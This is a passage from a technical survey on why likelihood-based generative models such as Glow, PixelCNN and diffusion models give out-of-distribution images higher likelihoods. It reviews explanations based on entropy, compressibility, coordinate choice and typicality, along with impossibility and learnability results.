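The other figures in the comparison suggest that the way the score is calculated is the main cause. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a flow's likelihood puts the two datasets in the right order, and three Glow-based scores reach AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98. The diffusion likelihood reaches only 0.635. Random error in the score could explain this result, since it pulls every AUROC towards 0.5, but it can't explain the diffusion likelihood's 0.753 for CelebA against SVHN. Glow's likelihoods are reversed on that pair, and random error can't lift an AUROC from below 0.5 to well above it. The score seems to measure something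 different from the likelihoods in the earlier tests.

Javid and colleagues also found that their denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 removes noise from the house numbers in SVHN with a smaller average error than from CIFAR-10 photographs. This pair is one of the two most strongly reversed in their benchmark. The ELBO is built from such errors, so we would expect a properly weighted bound from the same network to be reversed too, although the weights could change the result. The cause of the 0.545 AUROC is unconfirmed, but the evidence suggests that the paradox persists in diffusion models. Even at face value, an AUROC of 0.545 would mean that the likelihood hardly separates CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers.

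### Tabular data

The reversal is rare in tabular data, where each input is a row of separate features. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection, to avoid picking favourable cases. For each dataset, they trained a simple normalizing flow on half of the normal rows. They scored the other half and all the anomalies, and compared the flow's likelihood with 13 other detectors.

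The likelihood had the highest average AUROC of the fourteen methods, 0.858, and the next best had 0.836. It scored below 0.6 on five datasets and below 0.5 on only one, yeast (0.465). By contrast, Kim and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC over all the datasets, which requires labelled anomalies and probably inflates the absolute figures. But every method had this advantage, and using one setting for all 47 datasets limits how much tuning could correct failures on individual datasets.

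Kim and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of the paradox, because a low AUROC may only mean that a dataset is hard. They count a case as paradoxical if most other detectors beat the likelihood and the smallest winning margin exceeds a set threshold. No tabular dataset qualified. On yeast, eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.632. The definition is lenient toward the likelihood, since a single detector that wins by a tiny margin is enough to keep a case from counting as paradoxical. Using the largest margin instead makes little difference, however, because no detector beat the likelihood by more than 0.17 on any dataset. The count of one AUROC below 0.5 doesn't depend on the definition.

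Their explanation has two parts, the number of features and the correlations between them. For the first, they start from an identity. Let P be the distribution of normal data, Q that of the anomalies and p_θ the model:

average of log p_θ over P − average of log p_θ over Q = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here H is the entropy, the average of minus the log-density, which is higher for more spread-out distributions. A perfect model has p_θ = P, so the average likelihoods are reversed whenever H(P) − H(Q) is greater than KL(Q ‖ P). This can happen only if the anomalies are more concentrated than the normal data. Kim and colleagues show that, for independent features, a lower bound on the left-hand side falls in proportion to the number of features when this condition holds, so the possible size of the reversal grows with dimension.

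Suppose each feature of the normal data is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the anomalies differ only in having a standard deviation of 0.5. The anomalies then lie closer to the peak of the normal data's density. Even with that exact density as the score, the AUROC is 0.30 for one feature, 0.20 for two and 0.02 for ten. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

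To test the role of dimension, Kim and colleagues reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained flows on those. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | Outliers | 1,024 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |
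| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.948 |

Fewer components brought every AUROC closer to 0.5, which fits the idea that dimension magnifies any existing difference. But all three reversed pairs stayed reversed with only 30 components, a number typical of tabular data. Low dimension can make a reversal milder, but it doesn't explain why the likelihood usually ranks tabular anomalies correctly. According to the identity, the ranking also depends on how concentrated the anomalies are.

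The second part of the explanation is that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, while the columns of a table usually measure different things. Kim and colleagues gauge correlation by estimating the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and dividing it by the number of features. The ratio is at most 2% for their four image datasets and between 39% and 81% for the four tabular datasets listed alongside.

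Their tests on learned features complicate this account. ADBench also contains ten datasets of features that trained networks extracted from images and text. The flow's likelihood beat the other neural detectors on nine of these and was never clearly reversed, although it did no better than guessing on one text dataset. The estimated intrinsic dimensions of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN features are 23 and 18 out of 512, or about 4%. That percentage is higher than for raw pixels but far lower than for the tabular examples, so strong correlation alone doesn't produce the reversal.

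## Why do simpler images receive higher likelihoods?

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 ranked images from simple to complicated, giving a plain grey image the highest likelihood, followed by house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 photographs, and random static. Researchers have tried to explain this order by the variance of the pixels, the compressibility of the images, the entropy of the datasets, and what networks learn about neighbouring pixels. An explanation should also cover the asymmetry between datasets, since a model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods.

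### Smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood near an average image x₀ by a quadratic function:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of log p at x₀, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how log p curves. They averaged this expression over each dataset and subtracted. If both datasets have x₀ as their average image, the first two terms cancel:

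average over SVHN − average over CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixel values, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If log p curves downwards in every direction around x₀, a dataset that spreads less around x₀ has a higher average log p.

For the constant-volume version of Glow, and with correlations between pixels ignored, only the variance of each colour channel matters. Summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with values scaled from 0 to 1, the three variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The difference in average log-likelihood becomes

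[12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²] / 2σ²

where the α terms depend on the learned weights and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for z. Squares can't be negative, so SVHN comes out ahead whatever the weights are. That would explain why neither an ensemble nor early stopping removed the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less spread.

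The formula fits the asymmetry, because CIFAR-10 has the larger variance whichever dataset the model is trained on. It also fits the grey image, which lies near the centre of the data. Nalisnick and colleagues tested it further by moving every pixel value towards 128, which shrinks the variance. This "graying" raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

But the approximation is crude, as they acknowledge. It describes the density around an average image, which doesn't look like a real photograph, and the two datasets' average images differ by up to 38 brightness levels at some positions. The result about the weights applies only to constant-volume flows, and its derivation leaves out how the shifts in the coupling layers depend on the image.

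In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) tested the variance explanation by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, with a standard deviation of about 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.6 brightness levels. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance, but its other figures fit only a standard deviation.) The noise raised the pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet the noisy SVHN images now had lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

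This rules out the variance of individual pixels as the explanation, but the correlations that the simplified formula ignores could still matter. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.999. The variance of their difference is 2 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.0001. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.00004 to each pixel increases each pixel's variance by less than 0.1%, but it increases the variance of their difference by 80%. If the log-likelihood falls steeply as neighbouring pixels differ more in value, even faint noise will lower it a great deal.

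### Compressibility

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compared a wider range of datasets. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, followed by handwritten characters, MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing, all of which have large empty backgrounds. It assigned the lowest likelihoods to random noise.

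They measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression, for example as a PNG. Across all the datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Including blank images and pure noise makes a strong correlation easier to obtain, but Lu and colleagues found the same pattern within the CIFAR-10 test set alone. The rank correlation between a photograph's likelihood and how small it became as a JPEG file was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence.

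Serrà and colleagues also varied complexity directly by dividing noise images into square blocks and replacing each block with its average colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. This experiment can't separate the effects of complexity and variance, because averaging k × k independent values also divides their variance by k². Lu and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because adding faint noise makes an image harder to compress while leaving its pixel variance almost unchanged, and the likelihood falls.

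Diffusion models show the same pattern in the images they generate. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that the generated images with the highest likelihoods were blurry or cartoon-like, although the training data contained no cartoons. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), the most likely of 12,000 generated images were simple, with clean backgrounds, but were not necessarily the best.

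An image's negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the length of a code for that image, so a link between likelihood and compression is natural. It is more surprising that likelihoods from a model trained on animals and vehicles match so closely the compressed sizes from a general-purpose compressor that has never processed the training set. Serrà and colleagues note that compressed size would detect outliers about as well, or as badly, as the likelihood, and they build a corrected score by subtracting compressed size from the negative log-likelihood.

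### Lower entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show why a simple dataset has an advantage, using the identity that Kim and colleagues later applied to tabular data. To derive it, let q be the density of an OOD dataset Q, and p_θ the model. Adding and subtracting log q(x) gives

average over Q of log p_θ(x)
= average of log q(x) − average of [log q(x) − log p_θ(x)]
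= −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ p_θ)

The entropy H(Q) is the average code length under the best possible code for Q, and the divergence is the extra length that results from using the model instead. The same holds for the training distribution P. The OOD data therefore have the higher average likelihood when their entropy deficit exceeds their extra divergence from the model:

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ)

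The earlier example with Gaussian features shows how large the effect can be in an image-sized space, even with an exact model. Let P be N(0, I) and Q be N(0, 0.25 I), both in 3,072 dimensions. In nats, the units of natural logarithms:

- The entropy deficit is 3,072 × ln 2, or about 2,129 nats.
- The divergence KL(Q ‖ P) is 3,072 × ½(0.25 − 1 + ln 4), or about 977 nats.
- Q therefore gains 2,129 − 977 = 1,152 nats on average.

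We can check this from the density. Up to a constant, log p(x) is minus half the squared length of x. The average squared length is 3,072 for P and 768 for Q, and half the difference is again 1,152.

A higher average likelihood doesn't guarantee a higher likelihood for every image, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean. In this example, the variances of log p(x) are 1,536 under P and 96 under Q, so a random draw from Q has a higher likelihood than one from P with probability at least 1 − (1,536 + 96)/1,152², or more than 99.8%.

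Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure these terms for real datasets, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The published BPD figures do allow some limits. Any model's average BPD on a dataset is at least the dataset's entropy per dimension, so the 2.057 BPD of the Glow model trained on SVHN caps the entropy of SVHN. The network of van den Oord and colleagues similarly caps that of CIFAR-10 at about 3.00. Two cases are exact: a single fixed image has zero entropy, and uniformly random pixel values have 8 bits each. This splits the scores of the CIFAR-10 Glow model as follows, in BPD:

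| Images scored | Score | Entropy | Divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.589 | 0 | 0.589 |
| SVHN | 2.389 | at most 2.057 | at least 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | at most 3.00 | at least 0.464 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 | 8 | 7.773 |

The grey image has no entropy and diverges only modestly from the model, while static has high entropy and high divergence. The same reasoning explains the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-10 has more entropy than SVHN, so a model trained on SVHN could give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood only if CIFAR-10 diverged less from the model than SVHN does.

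Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, raised the entropy of SVHN images by adding noise. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, the AUROC rose to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of that size has an entropy of about 3.4 bits per value. The noisy images have at least as much entropy as the noise alone, so no model could give them an average below about 3.4 BPD, which is close to the 3.464 BPD of CIFAR-10. The result supports the role of entropy, but it would hold for almost any images with this much noise, whatever they showed.

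*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) offers a related account based on intrinsic dimension. Simple images vary in few independent directions, so a model can give them high density while placing very little probability around them, which is why it doesn't generate them.

Entropy explains why simple images have an advantage, but not why their divergence from the model is small enough for that advantage to give them higher likelihoods. If a perfect model of CIFAR-10 gave SVHN's house numbers zero density, their divergence from it would be infinite. For the Glow model, the divergence is at most 2.389 BPD, which is SVHN's total score. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor model fit may therefore be part of the problem.

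### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the coupling layers of flows, which use one part of the image to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for the rest:

new value = (old value + t) × exp(s)

The volume term of the likelihood is the sum of the s values, so training favours large ones. But a large scale pushes the new value far from zero, where the Gaussian density is low, unless old value + t is already close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when −t accurately predicts the old value. If the predictions are typically off by 0.1, the layer can multiply the error by about 10, which adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, for each value. If they are off by only 0.01, the layer can add 4.6 nats for each value.

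In the common checkerboard arrangement, every pixel that a layer must predict has visible neighbours on all sides. A layer can predict that a pixel surrounded by black is also black, and this rule works equally well for clothing and for digits. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a small Real NVP trained on FashionMNIST and found that the predictions were accurate for MNIST digits too.

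In another arrangement, each layer predicted one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted poorly, as expected, but later layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing can't predict the top of a digit from its bottom, so Kirichenko and colleagues infer that the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and that the next layer decoded it.

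They then made both shortcuts harder to use. When they narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers so that these could no longer copy their input, FashionMNIST received higher likelihoods than MNIST. With CelebA as the training data, the gap shrank, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than CelebA. Weakening the effect by restricting the shortcuts is stronger evidence that they cause it than a correlation would be, though the fix was only partial.

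Flows also have the capacity to tell datasets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two cleanly. But the separation didn't extend to other outliers, as a flow trained this way gave CelebA faces about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10.

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured how much of the likelihood such local features account for. They compared Glow's likelihoods with several alternatives:

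- A score based only on the difference between each pixel and the average of its neighbours had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood.
- Small Glow models that processed each 8-by-8 patch separately, and so could never relate distant parts of an object, reached more than 0.95.
- A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Combining the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another gives a picture that looks mostly like the one supplying the phases. But its likelihood had a correlation below 0.05 with that image's likelihood, and above 0.8 with that of the image supplying the amplitudes.

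Local features also help explain why the divergence is small. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow model on a million varied pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. It scored 3.41 BPD on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 3.40 of a model trained on CIFAR-10. Leaving CIFAR images out of the training set made little difference. Most of what a flow learns from CIFAR-10 therefore applies to photographs in general.

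The choice of network also affects how well the model detects unfamiliar images. Glow normally uses convolutions, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. The fully connected model fitted FashionMNIST much worse than the convolutional one (4.8 BPD compared with 2.9) but was much better at distinguishing it from MNIST (an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.15).

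### One ranking, whatever the training data

If every model learns much the same local features, the asymmetry is no longer puzzling. Suppose that two models, trained on different datasets, rank all images identically. Swapping which dataset counts as familiar then turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, and the two values always sum to 1. For two perfect detectors they would sum to 2. Kirichenko and colleagues give the figures for Glow:

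| Datasets | AUROC, trained on the first | AUROC, trained on the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.055 | 0.991 | 1.046 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.064 | 0.999 | 1.063 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.529 | 1.220 |

The SVHN model scores near-perfectly and the CIFAR-10 model fails because both rank images in almost the same order, with house numbers at the top. Schirrmeister and colleagues confirmed this agreement directly with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images, whose likelihoods had rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. The training data matter more for CelebA and CIFAR-10. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) found these two datasets too similar in compressed size to tell apart by that measure.

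Coupling layers can't be the whole cause, however. Osada and colleagues found an advantage for simpler images in five kinds of flow, and point out that PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, shows the reversal too. Lu and colleagues compared models with quite different designs. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet and a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs similarly, with a correlation of 0.89.

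Lu and colleagues also tested whether simple images receive higher likelihoods because the training set contains simple images. They selected the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest likelihoods, which are the most complicated, and trained new models on those alone. They trained other models on only the single least likely image. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's likelihoods and those of the same kind of model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Where there are two values, they come from different stages of training.

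| Model | Untrained | Trained on the least likely 10% | Trained on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00 at both stages | 0.89 and 0.84 |
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 at both stages |

Glow's design favours simple images to some extent even before training, whereas iGPT and PixelCNN++ learn the preference, and can do so without any simple examples. Lu and colleagues regard the reason as an open problem. One possible explanation is that even a complicated photograph contains many neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and a model that learns to predict those will do even better on a blank wall. PixelCNN++ is an exception when trained on a single image. It then ranks other images mostly by how closely they resemble that image, perhaps because it memorises too much.

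## Would a perfect model of the inputs be enough?

The models in these experiments only approximate the density of their training data, but some researchers argue that even the exact density could rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, so better models might not fix the reversal. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, attribute the problem to the coordinates used to record the inputs. Others attribute it to the fact that samples from high-dimensional distributions rarely come from the regions of highest density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath doubt that either argument explains why the models assign high likelihoods to images of house numbers, although they prove that no score can detect every kind of outlier.

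### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density p(x) = 2x. Values near 0 have the lowest density, so a density threshold rejects them first. We could equally well record u = x² or v = x⁴. Either one can be converted back to x, so neither loses any information. To get the density in a new coordinate, we divide the old density by the derivative of that coordinate:

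density of u = 2x / 2x = 1

density of v = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²)

| Point | Density of x | Density of u | Density of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| x = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

In u all the points tie. In v the order reverses, and a threshold rejects values near 1 first.

Le Lan and Dinh regard this as a defect because, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a detector's verdict should depend on the object and not on which of two equivalent descriptions we use. For densities that are positive everywhere on a convex space, they show how far the problem goes:

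- An invertible map can make any such distribution uniform, whatever its dimension, so that every input ties.
- An invertible map can give every input almost any density we choose, even if it changes only one coordinate.
- In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Insisting on a standard Gaussian, as many models do for z, therefore doesn't fix the ranking.

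Density can also conflict with intuition in ordinary coordinates. In another of their examples, nearly all pixels are dark, with colours spread evenly over a cube 10 brightness levels wide. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, from a cube one level wide, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, from another cube that size. The white cube has a thousandth of the volume of the dark one, so white and dark pixels have the same density. A density threshold therefore singles out only the grey pixels, which are hard to see, whereas most people would pick out the white ones as anomalies.

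*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect with trained detectors, as a warning to particle physicists. In its example, ordinary events follow N(0, 1) and anomalous ones N(1, 1). With one measurement x per event and the exact density, the AUROC is 0.64. Replacing x with its cumulative probability makes the ordinary events uniform, which lowers the AUROC to 0.5. Replacing x with tanh(x + 2) packs high values closely together, which raises the density where anomalies are common and lowers the AUROC to 0.25. A normalizing flow trained on a two-dimensional version failed in the same way. The effect was milder but still noticeable in a simulated collider search with realistic measurements.

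Another detector, trained to distinguish ordinary events from a mixture containing 10% anomalies, did equally well in all three coordinate systems. It estimates a ratio of two densities, and a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio p_OOD(x)/p(x) is unaffected for the same reason. Using a density threshold alone amounts to assuming that outliers are uniform in the chosen coordinates. For example, outliers spread evenly over v have density 4x³ over x, so most lie near x = 1, where a threshold on the density of v rejects first. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating such assumptions openly, for instance by choosing p_OOD.

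The choice of coordinates affects the results with Glow, whose densities put SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the right order in z but not in pixels. But it can't explain the whole paradox, because PixelCNN shows the reversal too. PixelCNN gives each digital image a probability, not a density, and recoding the images one for one leaves those probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete inputs, although decisions about which inputs to treat as identical can have a similar effect.

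### Inputs with zero density

Zhang and colleagues reply that a point outside the support stays outside it under any change of coordinates. In the example above, x = 1.5 is impossible, and so are the corresponding u = 2.25 and v = 5.06. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, the exact density separates them perfectly in any coordinates. Zhang and colleagues find it reasonable to assume disjoint supports but acknowledge that the assumption can't be tested.

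Le Lan and Dinh respond that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the supports overlap, because it can in principle turn any image into any other. This is true, but the overlap may be too small to matter. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a certain house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 image by at least 10 levels in each of its 3,072 values. The noise then contributes a factor of at most e^(−153,600) to the density of the house number, compared with about e^(−1,536) for a typical noisy photograph. Each particular photograph is itself improbable, but at 3 BPD this contributes only a further factor of about e^(−6,400). For a change of coordinates to give the house number the higher density, it would have to stretch each of the 3,072 axes, on average, more than 10²⁰ times as much around the photograph as around the house number.

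Such maps exist, but nobody would record images that way by accident. The argument about coordinates is much stronger when the familiar distribution could plausibly produce the outliers, because the differences in density may then be small enough for an ordinary choice of coordinates to reverse them.

### Density and typicality

A high-dimensional distribution may assign its highest density to inputs it almost never produces. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its centre, where the density is about e^1,536 times that at a typical sample. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so samples lie about √3,072, or 55, units away. This distance varies by only about 0.7, and the chance of a sample lying within 50 units of the centre is less than one in a trillion. Samples lie so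 far out because the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r^3,071, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 55.

The typical set captures where the samples actually fall. For a single input, it consists of every x that satisfies

|−log p(x) − H(P)| ≤ ε

where H(P) is the entropy and ε is a chosen tolerance. For the standard Gaussian the left-hand side equals |‖x‖² − 3,072|/2, so the typical set is a thin shell that excludes the centre.

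*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that house numbers, like the centre of the Gaussian, have high densities under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set. This would explain why the model never generates them. Similarly, the FashionMNIST model gives an all-black image the highest density of any image tested but never generates one. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore propose rejecting inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones.

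Their hypothesis concerns the trained model, but later researchers have read it as a claim about the true distribution. A rough count shows how it could also hold for the true distribution. Suppose CIFAR-10 has 3 bits of entropy per dimension and SVHN has 2. There are then roughly 2^9,216 typical photographs, each with probability 2^(−9,216), and 2^6,144 typical house numbers. If the true CIFAR-10 distribution gave each house number the same probability as a photograph, all the house numbers together would have a probability of only 2^(−3,072), so sampling from the distribution would practically never produce one.

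### Objections to the typical-set hypothesis

This account requires the supports to overlap, and Zhang and colleagues think that has implausible consequences. They prove (Proposition 2) that every test makes some errors if outliers have any chance of falling within the support of the familiar distribution. A detector must classify an input the same way whichever distribution it came from, so it is sometimes wrong about inputs that both can produce. The hypothesis therefore implies that no detector could perfectly separate images of house numbers from images of animals and vehicles.

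However, the unavoidable error can be negligible. The Gaussians from the entropy example, N(0, I) and N(0, 0.25 I) in 3,072 dimensions, overlap everywhere, but their samples lie about 55 and 28 units from the centre. A boundary at 40 units would misclassify fewer than one sample in 10^100 from either distribution. Yet the exact density of the first Gaussian is almost always higher for samples from the second than for its own. The situation that the typical-set hypothesis describes is therefore mathematically possible and can allow almost perfect detection.

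Overlap also means that a wrong model can detect outliers better than the right one. If p is the true density of the inputs and q is the density of the outliers, a model with density proportional to p(x)/q(x) ranks inputs by the optimal ratio, whereas p itself generally doesn't. To show this with a real network, Zhang and colleagues treated a published Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so they knew the true density exactly. They generated 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs, or passes through the data.

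| Density used as the score | Average BPD on new samples | AUROC against CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution (published Glow) | 3.45 | 0.96 |
| Partly trained model | 3.67 | 0.98 |

The partly trained model gave lower likelihoods to both sets of images, but the drop was larger for the faces. This is a strange consequence, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. When outliers do overlap with familiar inputs, the best score depends on both distributions, and a model can get closer to it by accident. These AUROCs aren't comparable with those from the earlier tests, because the familiar images were Glow's own samples, not photographs.

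Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a sequence has 100 independent digits, each 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Typical sequences have about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and each sequence with 75 ones has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. The first is about 850 billion times as likely, yet the typical set excludes it. If we add it to the set and remove one of the sequences with 75 ones, the set stays the same size but gains probability. A small region containing nearly all the probability can therefore include or exclude either sequence.

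One swap among more than 10²³ sequences would hardly affect a detector, but the example shows that rarity alone doesn't justify rejecting the sequence of ones. The better reason is that some other source, such as a faulty sensor, might produce it often. A typicality test thus relies on an assumption about the outliers, as a density threshold does. Its result also depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that when a change of variables makes the distribution uniform, every input has exactly the average log-density, so every input is typical.

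Zhang and colleagues conclude that estimation error is more likely than typicality to be the cause of the high likelihoods. Their objections make the typical-set hypothesis less attractive as an account of the true distribution, but we can't test it directly. No feasible sample could show whether images of house numbers have a total probability of zero or 2^(−3,072) under the CIFAR-10 distribution.

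### No score works against every outlier

Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 is more general. It covers any score that reduces an input to a single number, even one computed from the exact density. If different inputs can share a score, some other distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar inputs do. The detector performs at chance against those inputs, with an AUROC of 0.5. The proof constructs this other distribution by keeping the frequency of each score the same and redistributing probability among the inputs that share it.

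In one example, familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, so the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs gives one alternative distribution. Moving every point to the diagonal at the same distance from the centre gives another. The point (3, −4) becomes (3, 4) under the first and about (3.5, 3.5) under the second, both still 5 units from the centre. Neither the point's density under the Gaussian nor its typicality changes, so no threshold on either can detect these shifts. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that a single score can't distinguish these alternative distributions from one another either.

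Something close to this happens in practice. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gives almost the same range of likelihoods to NotMNIST, a set of pictures of letters, as to FashionMNIST. In tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, the typicality test flagged only about 1% of NotMNIST batches, even with 25 images per batch. A test that compared the images using more information from the model than a single likelihood per image flagged every batch of that size.

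Proposition 1 doesn't rule out perfect detection of outliers with zero density under the familiar distribution, because the distributions in its proof stay within that distribution's support. It's also unclear whether a detector should reject an input from such a distribution. The point (3, 4) is no more unusual under the original Gaussian than (3, −4), so the shift can only be detected from a batch. For example, the chance that 20 points in a row have coordinates with matching signs is about one in a million under the original distribution. *GradPCA* (2025) proves a similar impossibility result and therefore defines OOD inputs as those outside the support. It describes this as closer to the practical aim of finding inputs on which a model is likely to fail.

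### Learning from familiar inputs alone

Real detectors have samples, not the exact density. In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined when those samples are enough. They consider collections of problems, each pairing a familiar distribution with an OOD one. Detection is learnable for a collection if some algorithm, trained only on n labelled familiar inputs, comes within an error ε(n) of the best rule available to it on every problem, and ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. The answer depends on the collection:

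- If it contains every pair of distributions, detection isn't learnable, because some pairs overlap. For an input that both distributions can produce, the best verdict depends on how common outliers are, and the training data don't reveal that.
- If it contains every pair with disjoint supports, detection still isn't learnable for fully connected networks unless the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a large enough network suffices.
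- If the supports are always separated by at least some fixed distance, as in an idealised form of far-OOD detection, it is learnable under suitable conditions, for instance with a nearest-neighbour method on a closed and bounded input space.

Because digital images are finite in number, a detector that accepted only exact copies of its training images would meet the definition. It would never accept an outlier, and with enough training data it would memorise every familiar image. But there are 256^3,072 possible images, and the detector could need a training set of about that size.

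Fang and colleagues warn that near-OOD detection may not be learnable, because new classes of similar images may overlap with the familiar ones, but they leave the question open. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come only from having to choose a threshold. These worst-case results rule out a method that works for every pair of distributions, but not one that works for a particular kind of image.

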